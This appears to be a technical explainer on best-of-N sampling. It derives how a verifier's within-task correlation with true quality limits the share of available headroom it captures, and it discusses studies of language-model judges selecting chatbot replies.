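# How a verifier's correlation with true quality limits the gain from best-of-N sampling

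## Best-of-N selection, headroom and capture

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a generative AI model without retraining it. The model produces N answers to the same prompt, a second program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, call it the canonical way to turn extra computing power at the time of use into better results. Developers apply it to chatbot replies, maths problems, computer programs, generated video and robot movements. It requires N generations plus the scoring, instead of one generation, so it matters how much better the chosen answer is than a single attempt would have been.

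A task is one prompt, problem or scene for which the model generates several answers. Each answer is a candidate, and the N candidates for one task form the candidate pool. The verifier scores the candidates. It can be a program that runs a candidate's code against tests, a general language model instructed to grade (a language-model judge), or a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model as a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers to estimate how much people would like each one.

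Each candidate has a quality, Q, and a score, S. Q is its true value or the best available reference value, such as a human rating, or 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the number the verifier gives the candidate. In ordinary use only S is available, but measuring how well the selection works also requires Q, at least on a test set.

### Headroom and capture

The oracle is a hypothetical selector that knows Q and always picks the candidate of highest quality. It is useful only for measurement, since anyone who knew Q would not need a verifier. The baseline is a random pick from the same pool, whose expected quality is the pool's mean. Headroom is the oracle's expected quality minus that of the random pick.

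In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to robots. A candidate is a short sequence of movements, and its quality is the chance that the robot goes on to complete the job. They point out that headroom limits the gain whatever the verifier. If the N candidates are nearly identical, even a perfect verifier can improve the result very little.

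Capture is the share of the headroom that a real verifier obtains:

$$\text{capture} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

Here "selected" is the expected quality of the verifier's pick. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls the same ratio recovery. Capture is 0 when the verifier does as well as a random pick and 1 when it does as well as the oracle. The gain over a random pick is headroom times capture, so the same two-point gain could come from a good verifier with little headroom or a poor one with a lot.

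*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment that covers the whole range of capture, from 1 to 0. It used 512 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. With a perfect verifier, the selected answer was right on 77.2% of problems, which is also the share of problems with at least one right answer in the pool. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts cut accuracy to 53.1%, flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, and flipping half cut it to 21.1%, which is statistically no different from not selecting at all. If we take 21.1% as the random baseline, capture is about 0.57 with 10% flipped and 0.14 with 30% flipped, so a verifier that is right 70% of the time captures only about a seventh of the available gain. A verifier that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3%, almost no gain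 over the baseline.

Papers subtract different baselines, which changes the capture a lot. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports results on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos, with eight answers per question. A random answer from the pool is right 55.6% of the time, the best verifier reaches 62.0% and the oracle 78.8%. Measured from the random pick, the verifier captures 6.4 of 23.2 points, or about 0.28. This slightly overstates the capture, because the 62.0% includes some correct answers that the verifier supplied from outside the pool. The paper itself measures headroom from a majority vote among the eight answers, which is right 58.9% of the time. From that baseline, the same verifier captures 3.1 of 19.9 points, or 0.16. A majority vote is a sensible baseline for deciding whether a verifier is worth using. For studying how well the verifier ranks,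 Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, prefer the random pick because it separates the quality of the ranking from the number of candidates.

### One pool worked by hand

Landesberg gives an example with one prompt and four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle gets 0.90 and a random pick averages 0.7425, so the headroom is 0.1575.

Now suppose the verifier picks the second-best of the four candidates. Its capture is (0.70 − 0.7425) / 0.1575, or −0.27, which is worse than choosing at random would do on average. A random choice lands on the one outstanding answer a quarter of the time, and that chance lifts the mean above 0.70. The negative capture depends on how the qualities are spaced. If they had been 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the second-best candidate would have given a capture of +0.33.

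Suppose instead that the verifier gives all four candidates the same score. Ties are usually broken at random, so the expected quality is 0.7425. The capture is 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise −0.27, −0.33 or −0.40, which averages to zero. Partial ties reduce the capture less. If the verifier ties the 0.90 and 0.70 candidates for the top score, the expected quality is 0.80 and the expected capture is 0.37. Such ties occur in practice with judges that grade in round numbers.

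### Two kinds of correlation

Measuring capture requires Q for every candidate in a pool, which takes a lot of effort to collect. A more convenient approach would be to predict capture from a more familiar statistic, most obviously the correlation between score and quality.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of score against quality follows a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 when there is no linear trend and −1 for a perfect falling line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of candidate pairs that score and quality put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both rank correlations also range from −1 to 1. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), for instance, uses them to compare rankings of video generators under different versions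 of a benchmark.

Rank correlation has a good argument in its favor, because selection depends only on the ranks of the scores. Reddy and Karmakar show this by noting that squaring a set of positive scores, or stretching them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the winner unchanged. Such a stretch can change the Pearson correlation. But rank correlation gives a mix-up at the bottom of the pool as much weight as one at the top, even though best-of-N selects only the top-scoring candidate. Three invented verifiers for the four-candidate pool show both problems.

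| Verifier | Scores for the candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | Capture | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |

Verifier A swaps the top two candidates and ranks the rest correctly, so its rank correlation is high but its capture is negative. Verifier B ranks the best candidate first but reverses the other three, which sharply lowers its rank correlation without reducing its capture. Verifier C ranks every candidate correctly but gives the last one an extremely low score, so its Pearson correlation drops to 0.41 even though it still picks the best candidate.

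So neither correlation determines the capture in a single pool. With only four candidates, the correlation is also mostly noise. Even when scores are unrelated to quality, it is typically nearly 0.6 away from zero. Any useful relation between correlation and capture therefore has to hold on average over many tasks.

### Pooled and within-task correlation

There are two ways to take that average, and they can give very different results. The easier way is to put the candidates for all tasks in one list and compute a single correlation, called the pooled correlation (some papers call it global). The other way is to compare candidates only with others for the same task, which gives the within-task correlation, ρ.

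The table below has two invented tasks with three candidates each, and two verifiers, D and E, that score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Quality | Score from D | Score from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 80 | 90 |
| Easy | 0.80 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | 0.70 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 20 | 30 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 30 | 20 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 20 | 20 |

Pooled over all six candidates, D's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with quality, but within each task the correlation is zero. In both tasks D picks the middle candidate, whose quality equals the mean, so its capture is also zero. D's pooled correlation is high because it scores answers to the easy task above answers to the hard one, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same task. E differs from D by one swap of scores in each task. Its pooled correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.99, but its within-task correlation is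 0.87 and its capture is 1.

Landesberg explains the gap by splitting each score into the average for its task and the candidate's deviation from that average, and splitting quality the same way. The pooled correlation mixes agreement about the averages with agreement about the deviations. All candidates for a task share the same average, so only the deviations affect which one is chosen. He also sketches a proof that one can construct data with any pooled correlation strictly between 0 and 1 and any level of capture from 0 to 1, so the pooled correlation places no useful limit on capture. The pooled correlation is still useful for some purposes, such as comparing whole models on their average quality over many prompts.

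Reward models can have the reverse problem, ranking answers well within each pool but still having a poor pooled correlation. They are trained on choices between two answers to the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues note that such data determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt would not change any of the predicted choices, so the level of the scores is partly arbitrary from one prompt to the next.

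Studies compute within-task correlation differently. Jiang and colleagues compute a Pearson correlation in each pool and take the unweighted mean. Landesberg subtracts the task averages and computes one correlation over all the deviations, which gives more weight to tasks whose candidates differ a lot.

### Adding up over tasks

The question of weights comes up for capture too. Take one task with headroom 1 and capture 0.2, and another with headroom 3 and capture 0.6. The gains are 0.2 and 1.8, which is 2.0 out of a possible 4, so the total capture is 0.5. The plain mean of the two captures is 0.4. In general the total is an average in which each task counts in proportion to its headroom:

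$$\text{total capture} = \frac{\sum_i \text{headroom}_i \times \text{capture}_i}{\sum_i \text{headroom}_i}$$

Jiang and colleagues use the same weighting to compare selectors across scenes. The plain mean is a bad substitute, partly because capture can take extreme values when headroom is tiny. If three of four candidates are equally good and the fourth is slightly worse, picking the fourth gives a capture of −3, however small the difference. A few pools like that could dominate a plain mean, even though the choice of candidate hardly affects quality in them.

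When headroom is zero, capture is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is common with right-or-wrong answers, because a pool that is all right or all wrong leaves nothing to select. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) avoids this by testing its verifier only on prompts whose 32 answers include at least one right and one wrong, which left 472 prompts for GSM8K. Excluding the other prompts doesn't change total capture, since they add nothing to either sum. But it raises the average headroom and average gain per task, so the gain looks larger than it would over the full benchmark.

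The weights also matter for predicting total capture from correlations. Suppose the within-task correlations in the two-task example equal the captures, 0.2 and 0.6. Using the unweighted mean of the correlations would give a prediction of 0.4, but the total capture is 0.5, even though correlation equals capture in each task.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) used artificial scores with an adjustable correlation to human judgments, and found relative improvements of over 20% even at modest correlations. Two 2026 preprints, one by Landesberg and one by Jiang and colleagues, show that capture equals the within-task correlation in a simple Gaussian model. They are also the most direct tests of this relationship on real data. Real verifiers produce ties, and real qualities can be as lopsided as 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Does a correlation measured in advance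 still predict how much of the headroom a verifier will capture under those conditions?

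## The formula that links correlation to capture, and its assumptions

In the idealized case where score and quality both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution within a task, capture exactly equals the within-task correlation ρ for any number of candidates above one. Landesberg published this result in an appendix in March 2026, as a baseline for his data. Jiang and colleagues stated it as a proposition in September 2026 and named it the "Verifier-quality law". The proof is short, but it relies on several assumptions that may not hold for real verifiers.

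### Deriving the formula

For a single task, the qualities of the candidates the generator could produce have mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q. Only the order of the verifier's scores affects which candidate is picked, so we can rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Jiang and colleagues split quality into a part that moves with the score and a part that does not. In the original units of quality, their model is

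$$Q = \mu + \sigma_Q\left(\rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E\right)$$

where S and E are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. E stands for everything about quality that the score misses, such as a factual error in a well-written answer. The square root keeps the standard deviation of Q at σ_Q, because the variances of independent quantities add up and ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. With ρ = 0.6, for example, the coefficients are 0.6 on the score and 0.8 on E.

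Suppose the generator produces N candidates and the verifier picks the one with the highest S. A randomly picked candidate has expected quality μ, since S and E both average zero.

The verifier picks the candidate with the highest of N independent standard normal scores, and that score has mean m_N, the expected maximum. The choice depends only on the scores, which are independent of E, so the winner's E may be very bad in any one pool but averages zero over many pools. The expected quality of the verifier's pick is therefore μ + σ_Q·ρ·m_N.

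The oracle picks the largest Q directly. A sum of independent normal quantities is itself normal, so the candidates' qualities are N independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q. The best of them has expected quality μ + σ_Q·m_N. Subtracting the random pick from each gives

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma_Q\,m_N, \qquad \text{headroom} = \sigma_Q\,m_N, \qquad \text{capture} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_Q\,m_N}{\sigma_Q\,m_N} = \rho$$

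Capture doesn't depend on N because the expected maximum cancels. Suppose answers to a prompt average 60 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and ρ is 0.5. With four candidates, m_N is 1.03, so the oracle's picks average 70.3 points and the verifier's 65.1. With 64 candidates, the averages are 83.4 and 71.7. In both cases the verifier captures half of the available improvement.

### Better verifier or more candidates?

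The gain is proportional to ρ but grows more and more slowly with N. The table gives m_N and the resulting gains, in standard deviations of quality, for two verifiers.

| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum (m_N) | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

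At N = 4, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the gain from 0.31 to 0.41. Doubling the number of candidates to eight instead increases it to 0.43. At N = 16, the same increase in ρ adds as much as quadrupling the number of candidates to 64. A verifier with ρ = 0.3 and 64 candidates does about as well as one with ρ = 0.68 and four candidates. Whether it is cheaper to add candidates or improve the verifier depends on the cost of generation and on whether anyone can build the better verifier.

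Correlations are hard to picture, so it may help to translate them into pairwise accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that the verifier puts in the right order. Under the Gaussian model this is

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A verifier with a correlation of 0.3 orders about 60% of pairs correctly. This rises to about 67% at a correlation of 0.5, 80% at 0.8 and 86% at 0.9. A verifier that orders 67% of pairs correctly therefore captures half the headroom, and improving from 60% to 67% raises the gain by two thirds.

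It would be a mistake to treat ρ as a property of the verifier alone, because it also depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose a verifier's raw score is the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the candidates' qualities have a standard deviation of 10 points, then

$$\rho = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.45$$

and the gain at N = 4 is 4.6 points. Now switch to a generator whose candidates are half as spread out, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The verifier is just as noisy as before, but ρ drops to 0.24 and the gain to 1.2 points. Halving the spread halves the headroom and also nearly halves the capture, so almost three quarters of the gain disappears. A correlation measured on one generator's answers can thus be badly wrong for another generator, even on the same prompts.

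### An older version from personnel selection

Psychologists worked on essentially the same problem in the first half of the twentieth century, when employers and armies used tests to choose people. The test score corresponds to S, and their criterion, later job performance, corresponds to Q. They called the correlation between the two the test's validity.

Taylor and Russell (1939) objected to the then-common practice of judging a test by how much it reduces the typical error in predicting one person's performance. By that measure, a test with a validity of 0.50 is only 13% efficient, because 1 − √(1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.13. They instead asked what share of the people hired would succeed. If half of all employees count as successful, an employer who uses this test to hire the top-scoring tenth of applicants raises that share to 84%.

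The derivation above shows why the 13% figure is misleading. At ρ = 0.5, the coefficient on E is 0.87, so predictions about an individual candidate are nearly as uncertain with the score as without it. But the expected E of the winner is zero, so this uncertainty doesn't lower the average result of selection. Squaring the correlation is also misleading, because a score with ρ = 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variance in quality but captures 50% of the headroom.

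The closest precedent is Brogden's *A new coefficient* (1949). Its "selective efficiency" is the same ratio as capture, with the criterion score in place of quality. Brogden cited his 1946 paper for the proof that the ordinary correlation coefficient equals this ratio under certain conditions.

Brogden illustrates the ratio with 51 people, of whom a yes-or-no predictor selects 12. The mean criterion score is 4.00 for the whole group, 4.91 for the selected people and 6.02 for the 12 highest scorers. The selective efficiency is 0.91 / 2.02, or 0.45.

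His conditions are weaker than the Gaussian model. He required that average quality rise in a straight line with the score (a linear regression of quality on score), and that the distributions of score and quality have the same shape. That shape could be lopsided or flat. He was concerned with hiring a fixed fraction of a large group, whereas best-of-N picks one winner from a small pool, but the argument carries over easily. With a linear regression, the gain is ρ·σ_Q times the expected highest score in a pool, with scores measured in standard deviations from their mean. Call that expected highest score k_N(S), and call the same quantity for quality k_N(Q). Then

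$$\text{capture} = \rho \times \frac{k_N(S)}{k_N(Q)}$$

If the two distributions have the same shape, the fraction is 1 and capture equals ρ. In the Gaussian model, k_N(S) and k_N(Q) both equal m_N.

This version of the formula also applies when score and quality have distributions of different shapes. If quality is normally distributed and the verifier only outputs pass or fail, with half of the candidates passing, the standardized score is either +1 or −1. The highest score in a pool of N is +1 unless every candidate fails, so its expected value is 1 − 2^(1−N). Capture is then 0.89ρ at N = 2, 0.85ρ at N = 4 and only 0.43ρ at N = 64. With 64 candidates, about 32 pass, and the verifier cannot choose among them. Adding candidates increases the oracle's advantage but barely changes the average quality of the pick. ρ therefore overestimates capture when scores are coarse or tied, especially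 in larger pools.

Brogden also pointed out that the units of the criterion must be meaningful. Counting objects produced is fine, but he thought researchers often couldn't tell whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. The same problem arises when Q is a human rating. Stretching the scale of Q changes the headroom, the gain and usually the capture, unlike stretching the scale of S. If moving from four stars to five is worth more to users than moving from two to three, a capture computed in stars will be somewhat wrong.

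Statisticians have studied, in more general terms, the Q that belongs to the highest S. They call it a concomitant of an order statistic (a value picked by its rank, such as the maximum). The standard model for concomitants is the same linear equation with an independent error.

### Which assumptions matter

Landesberg starts with quality and writes the score as ρ times quality plus noise, while Jiang and colleagues start with the score. The two versions are equivalent when the distributions are normal, but not otherwise. The proof requires the version in which average quality at a given score is a linear function of that score.

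Even when the score is a straight-line function of quality plus noise, average quality may not be a straight-line function of the score. Suppose quality Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is Q plus normal noise. The average quality at a given score is then the probability that an answer with that score is right. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so it follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

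Landesberg lists ties, unusual behavior in the tails and noise that varies with quality as reasons why real data could depart from ρ. Noise that varies with quality is a problem only when it makes average quality a nonlinear function of the score, or when it changes the shape of one of the distributions. Otherwise, E can vary more at some scores than at others without changing the gain, because the selected candidate's expected quality depends only on the average of E at each score.

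The formula's prediction also depends on the scale of the scores, even though the selection depends only on their ranking. Suppose S is normal and ρ is 0.5, but the verifier outputs e^S instead of S, as when software turns a log-probability into a probability. The ranking doesn't change, so the capture is still 0.5. But the Pearson correlation between e^S and quality is only 0.38, because the exponential stretches the high scores and makes their relationship with quality nonlinear. One remedy is to replace each score with the normal value at the same percentile before computing the correlation. This makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't change which sample is selected.

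### Estimating the correlation

The ρ in the formula is the correlation over all candidates the generator could produce for a task. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from small pools. Jiang and colleagues use the average of per-pool correlations, which is biased toward zero.

With two candidates, every pool has a correlation of +1 or −1, so the average across pools is Kendall's correlation, which is 0.33 when the true ρ is 0.5. At N = 4, the average is about 15% too low when correlations are modest, so a true ρ of 0.30 shows up as roughly 0.26. At N = 16, it is about 3% too low. The Gaussian model therefore predicts a capture slightly above the average correlation in pools of four. Landesberg's single correlation over all the deviations avoids this bias because small pools shrink the covariance and the variances by the same factor.

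Differences between tasks create another complication. In the Gaussian model the headroom of task i is σ_i·m_N, where σ_i is the standard deviation of quality for that task. Since total capture weights each task by its headroom, it becomes

$$\text{total capture} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Jiang and colleagues use headroom weights when they extend their law to different conditions, and they note that the weights are necessary when the scale of quality varies. However, their empirical estimate of ρ does not use them.

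In the earlier two-task example, total capture was 0.5 and the unweighted average of the correlations was 0.4. Landesberg's method gives 0.45 if the scores are equally spread in both tasks, and 0.56 if their spread is proportional to the spread of quality. So even if the Gaussian formula holds exactly in every task, the choice of average can move the prediction by several points in either direction. A gap of that size between correlation and capture isn't strong evidence against the formula unless both weight the tasks the same way.

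### Dropping the normal distribution

We can write the gain without assuming a particular distribution or a linear relationship between score and quality, as long as the candidates are independent draws and no scores tie. Let F(S) be the percentile of score S, expressed as the share, from 0 to 1, of possible candidates for the task that score lower.

A candidate wins if all of its N − 1 rivals score lower, which happens with probability F(S)^(N−1). At N = 4, a candidate at the 90th percentile wins 73% of the time and one at the median 12.5% of the time. To get the expected quality of the winner, multiply each candidate's quality by its chance of winning, take the average and multiply by N. A random pick gives each candidate a chance of 1/N instead, which is also the average of F(S)^(N−1). The difference between the two is a covariance:

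$$\text{gain} = N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(Q,\; F(S)^{N-1}\right)$$

The formula depends on the scores only through their ranks, as it should. As N grows, F(S)^(N−1) becomes nearly zero except at the highest scores, so the candidates there matter most. At N = 4, half of all winners come from the top 16% of possible scores. At N = 16 they come from the top 4%, and at N = 64 from the top 1%. An ordinary correlation gives no special weight to that top 1%, so it may not reflect serious problems there. For instance, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found that a reward model's best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

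With N = 2 the power disappears and capture takes a simple form:

$$\text{capture at } N=2 \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q, F_S(S))}{\mathrm{Cov}(Q, F_Q(Q))}$$

Here F_S and F_Q are the percentiles of score and quality. Statisticians call this ratio the Gini correlation. It uses the actual values of quality but only the ranks of the scores, so it falls between the Pearson and rank correlations.

A more intuitive way to compute it is to take the absolute difference in quality between each pair of candidates, count it as positive if the verifier scores the better candidate higher and negative if it scores the worse one higher, and divide the total by the sum of the absolute differences. This is Kendall's correlation with each pair weighted by its difference in quality. For right-or-wrong answers, it reduces to 2·AUC − 1, where AUC is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one.

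Verifier A in the earlier four-candidate example swaps only the top two, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly and has a Kendall's correlation of 0.67. But the pair it gets wrong has a quality difference of 0.20, and the differences for the other five pairs add up to only 0.47. If the pool is two of these candidates chosen at random, the capture is (0.47 − 0.20) / (0.47 + 0.20), or 0.40.

### Same correlation, different capture

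Two hypothetical verifiers show how much can depend on where the errors are. Suppose quality is normally distributed. Verifier H scores every above-average candidate exactly right but gives each below-average candidate a random below-average score. Verifier L does the reverse, scoring every below-average candidate exactly right and giving each above-average candidate a random above-average score.

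The two verifiers are mirror images, so they have the same Pearson (0.82), Spearman and Kendall correlations with quality. Both produce normally distributed scores without ties. We calculated the following captures ourselves.

| Candidates (N) | Capture of H | Capture of L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

With two candidates, picking the better one is the same as rejecting the worse one, so the captures are equal. H does better as the number of candidates grows, because almost every pool contains some above-average candidates and H ranks those perfectly. L can only avoid the below-average half, so its pick is a random above-average candidate, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on average, however many candidates there are.

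Neither result contradicts the Gaussian formula, because average quality isn't a straight line in the score in either case. It is flat in the lower half for H and in the upper half for L. The correlations alone don't distinguish H from L. This seems relevant to real verifiers, since one that catches obvious failures but can't separate good answers from excellent ones resembles L. Measuring capture at a few values of N would reveal the problem, because the Gaussian formula implies that capture should stay constant.

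### A general ceiling on the gain

H captures more than its correlation at every N in the table. The covariance formula leads to a bound on how far above ρ capture can go. The bound, given below, is our own derivation rather than a published result about verifiers.

Each possible score has an average quality, taken over the candidates with that score. These averages form a curve when plotted against the score, and the curve can have any shape. The correlation ratio, η, is the standard deviation of the averages divided by σ_Q. It measures how much of the spread in quality the score accounts for when any curve is allowed, whereas ρ measures only the straight-line relationship. η is therefore never smaller than the absolute value of ρ, and the two are equal when the curve is a straight line.

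Only these averages affect the covariance in the gain formula, because the remaining variation in quality averages to zero at each score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations. One of them is η·σ_Q. The other is the standard deviation of F(S)^(N−1). Since F(S) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean of F(S)^(N−1) is 1/N and the mean of its square is 1/(2N − 1), so

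$$\mathrm{SD}\left(F(S)^{N-1}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N-1} - \frac{1}{N^2}} = \frac{N-1}{N\sqrt{2N-1}}$$

Multiplying by N gives the ceiling:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \eta\,\sigma_Q\,\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}$$

This holds for any distribution of quality. If quality is normal, the headroom is σ_Q·m_N, and dividing by it gives a ceiling on capture.

| Candidates (N) | Ceiling on capture, normal quality | Ceiling if η = 0.3 |
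|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02η | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.10η | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.53η | 0.46 |
| 64 | 2.39η | 0.72 |

For small pools, the maximum possible capture is only slightly higher than the Gaussian model predicts. With four candidates and normally distributed quality, a verifier whose score accounts for 0.3 of the standard deviation of quality can capture at most a third of the headroom, whatever the shape of the relationship between score and quality. The Gaussian model predicts a capture of 0.30.

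The ceiling soon stops being useful as the pool grows, because capture can't exceed 1 and at N = 64 the ceiling is above 1 for any η greater than 0.42. Capture would reach the ceiling only if average quality rose with the score S in proportion to F(S)^(N−1). At N = 64, average quality would then be almost flat until the top few percent of scores and rise steeply from there. Such a verifier would be good at spotting rare, outstanding answers but uninformative about the rest.

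H and L both have η = 0.90, so their ceiling at N = 4 is just under 1. H nearly reaches it at 0.97, but L is far below it at 0.71. A low η therefore rules out high capture in a small pool, but a high η doesn't guarantee it. Estimating η also takes more data than estimating ρ, because it requires fitting a curve of unknown shape instead of a line.

The ceiling uses η because capture can exceed ρ, even in the smallest pools. Suppose the score S is normally distributed, and an answer is right (Q = 1) when S is above 0 and wrong (Q = 0) otherwise. The correlation between S and Q is only 0.80, because Q is a step function of S rather than a linear one. But whenever the pool contains a right answer, the highest-scoring candidate is right, so capture is 1 for every N. η is also 1, since the score fully determines quality.

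The same example shows that the Gaussian formula for the gain can give impossible results when quality has a maximum. Half of the answers are right, so the mean quality and σ_Q are both 0.5. At N = 4, the formula ρ·σ_Q·m_N predicts a gain of 0.41, close to the true gain of 0.44. At N = 8, it predicts a gain of 0.57, which would raise the average quality of the selected answer to 1.07, above the maximum of 1.

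## Chatbot replies: language-model judges choosing the best of four

Landesberg's March 2026 preprint tests the formula on real chatbot replies. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with anonymous language models, with four replies to each prompt from different model configurations. A language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and Landesberg compared the judge's picks with stored reference labels.

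The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 when pooled across tasks but only 0.27 within tasks. The judge captured 21.0% of the headroom, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 23%. The Gaussian formula predicts 27%, which is six points too high. Anyone who used the pooled correlation to predict capture would have expected more than twice the actual gain.

The gain was also small in absolute terms. Landesberg reports that average quality is 78.5 points out of 100 when the oracle replaces the judge on a random 10% of the prompts, and 81.2 when it replaces the judge on 50%. Extrapolating linearly to 0% and 100% gives about 77.8 points for the judge's picks and about 84.6 for the oracle's. Since the judge captured 21% of the headroom, the gap between these two scores is the remaining 79%. The full headroom is therefore about 8.5 points, and the judge beat a random pick by only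 about 1.8 points.

### Where the replies and labels came from

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built the data by randomly selecting 5,000 opening messages in English and generating replies with five configurations. Three configurations used Llama 3.3 70B. The first had a standard system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the second had the same prompt but a different random seed, and the third had a modified prompt. The fourth configuration used the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fifth gave deliberately poor and confusing replies, and Landesberg left it out of the main test. The remaining four replies to each message were often similar, which helps explain the small headroom.

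The reference labels come from GPT-5, not human votes. Landesberg and Narayan had it score every reply once from 0 to 100. They used temperature 1.0, at which the output varies from run to run, because the more repeatable temperature 0 was not available. "Quality" in this experiment therefore means a single, somewhat random GPT-5 score. The 2026 preprint calls the labels proxies for true quality, but it also contrasts them with model-made labels in a way that suggests they came from people.

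It is less clear which model was the judge. Landesberg's preprint says GPT-5, but Landesberg and Narayan say they used GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge and GPT-5 only for the labels. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), which reanalyzed a public sample of the data, also lists GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the labels, citing the data's documentation. The preprint takes its labels from a field called "oracle_label", which is also the name of the reference-label field in the authors' software, according to PyPI's *Causal Judge Evaluation* page.

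The main judge was probably GPT-4.1-nano, not GPT-5 as the preprint states, so the 21% shouldn't count as evidence about GPT-5. If the judge had been GPT-5, its scores would have had a within-task correlation of only 0.27 with its own earlier scores. That is hard to believe because, in the same preprint, GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 on a 500-prompt sample and GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the headroom in a separate audit of 40 prompts. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with scores from GPT-5.2, he found a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-task correlation of 0.29, close to the main result.

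The formula can still be tested despite both problems, because it relates any score to any reference value. Even random noise in the labels does little harm to the test. In the Gaussian model, noise leaves the judge's average gain unchanged but inflates the headroom, because the oracle picks the reply with the highest label, noise included. The correlation and the capture therefore fall by the same factor. But both may be lower than they would be with a more reliable label, and neither measures how much better people would find the selected replies.

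### Why the pooled correlation was so much higher

Differences between prompt averages account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The remaining 26% and 19% come from differences among replies to the same prompt.

These shares determine how much each kind of agreement contributes to the pooled correlation:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\;\rho \;\approx\; 0.77\, r_{\text{between}} + 0.22\,\rho$$

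Here r_between is the correlation between the judge's average score for a prompt and the average label for that prompt. With a pooled correlation of 0.47 and ρ of 0.27, r_between must be about 0.53. The within-task term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47, so a judge with the same r_between that ranked replies to the same prompt at random would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41.

Even with these variance shares fixed, the pooled correlation doesn't determine capture. A pooled correlation of 0.47 could come from an r_between of 0.61 and a ρ of 0, in which case the judge captures nothing in the Gaussian model, or from an r_between of 0.32 and a ρ of 1, in which case it captures everything.

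Landesberg fitted a curve that converts each judge's scores to the scale of the labels, constrained so that a reply with a higher original score never ranks below one with a lower score. Averaged over five judges, this calibration raised the pooled correlation by about 23% but lowered capture by 0.3 percentage points. It made the scores better estimates of quality without reversing the order of any replies, so the choice among them hardly changed.

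The gap is narrower when more of the variance is within tasks. In a set of maths problems that Landesberg calls PPE-MATH, 70% of the variance in the labels is between answers to the same problem. The pooled correlation for that set was 0.38 and the within-task correlation was 0.30.

### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The fourth column below is the capture minus the Gaussian prediction, in percentage points.

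| Judge | Within-task correlation | Capture | Difference from prediction | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% | −0.6 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% | +5.7 | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% | −3.4 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% | −3.2 | 55.2% |
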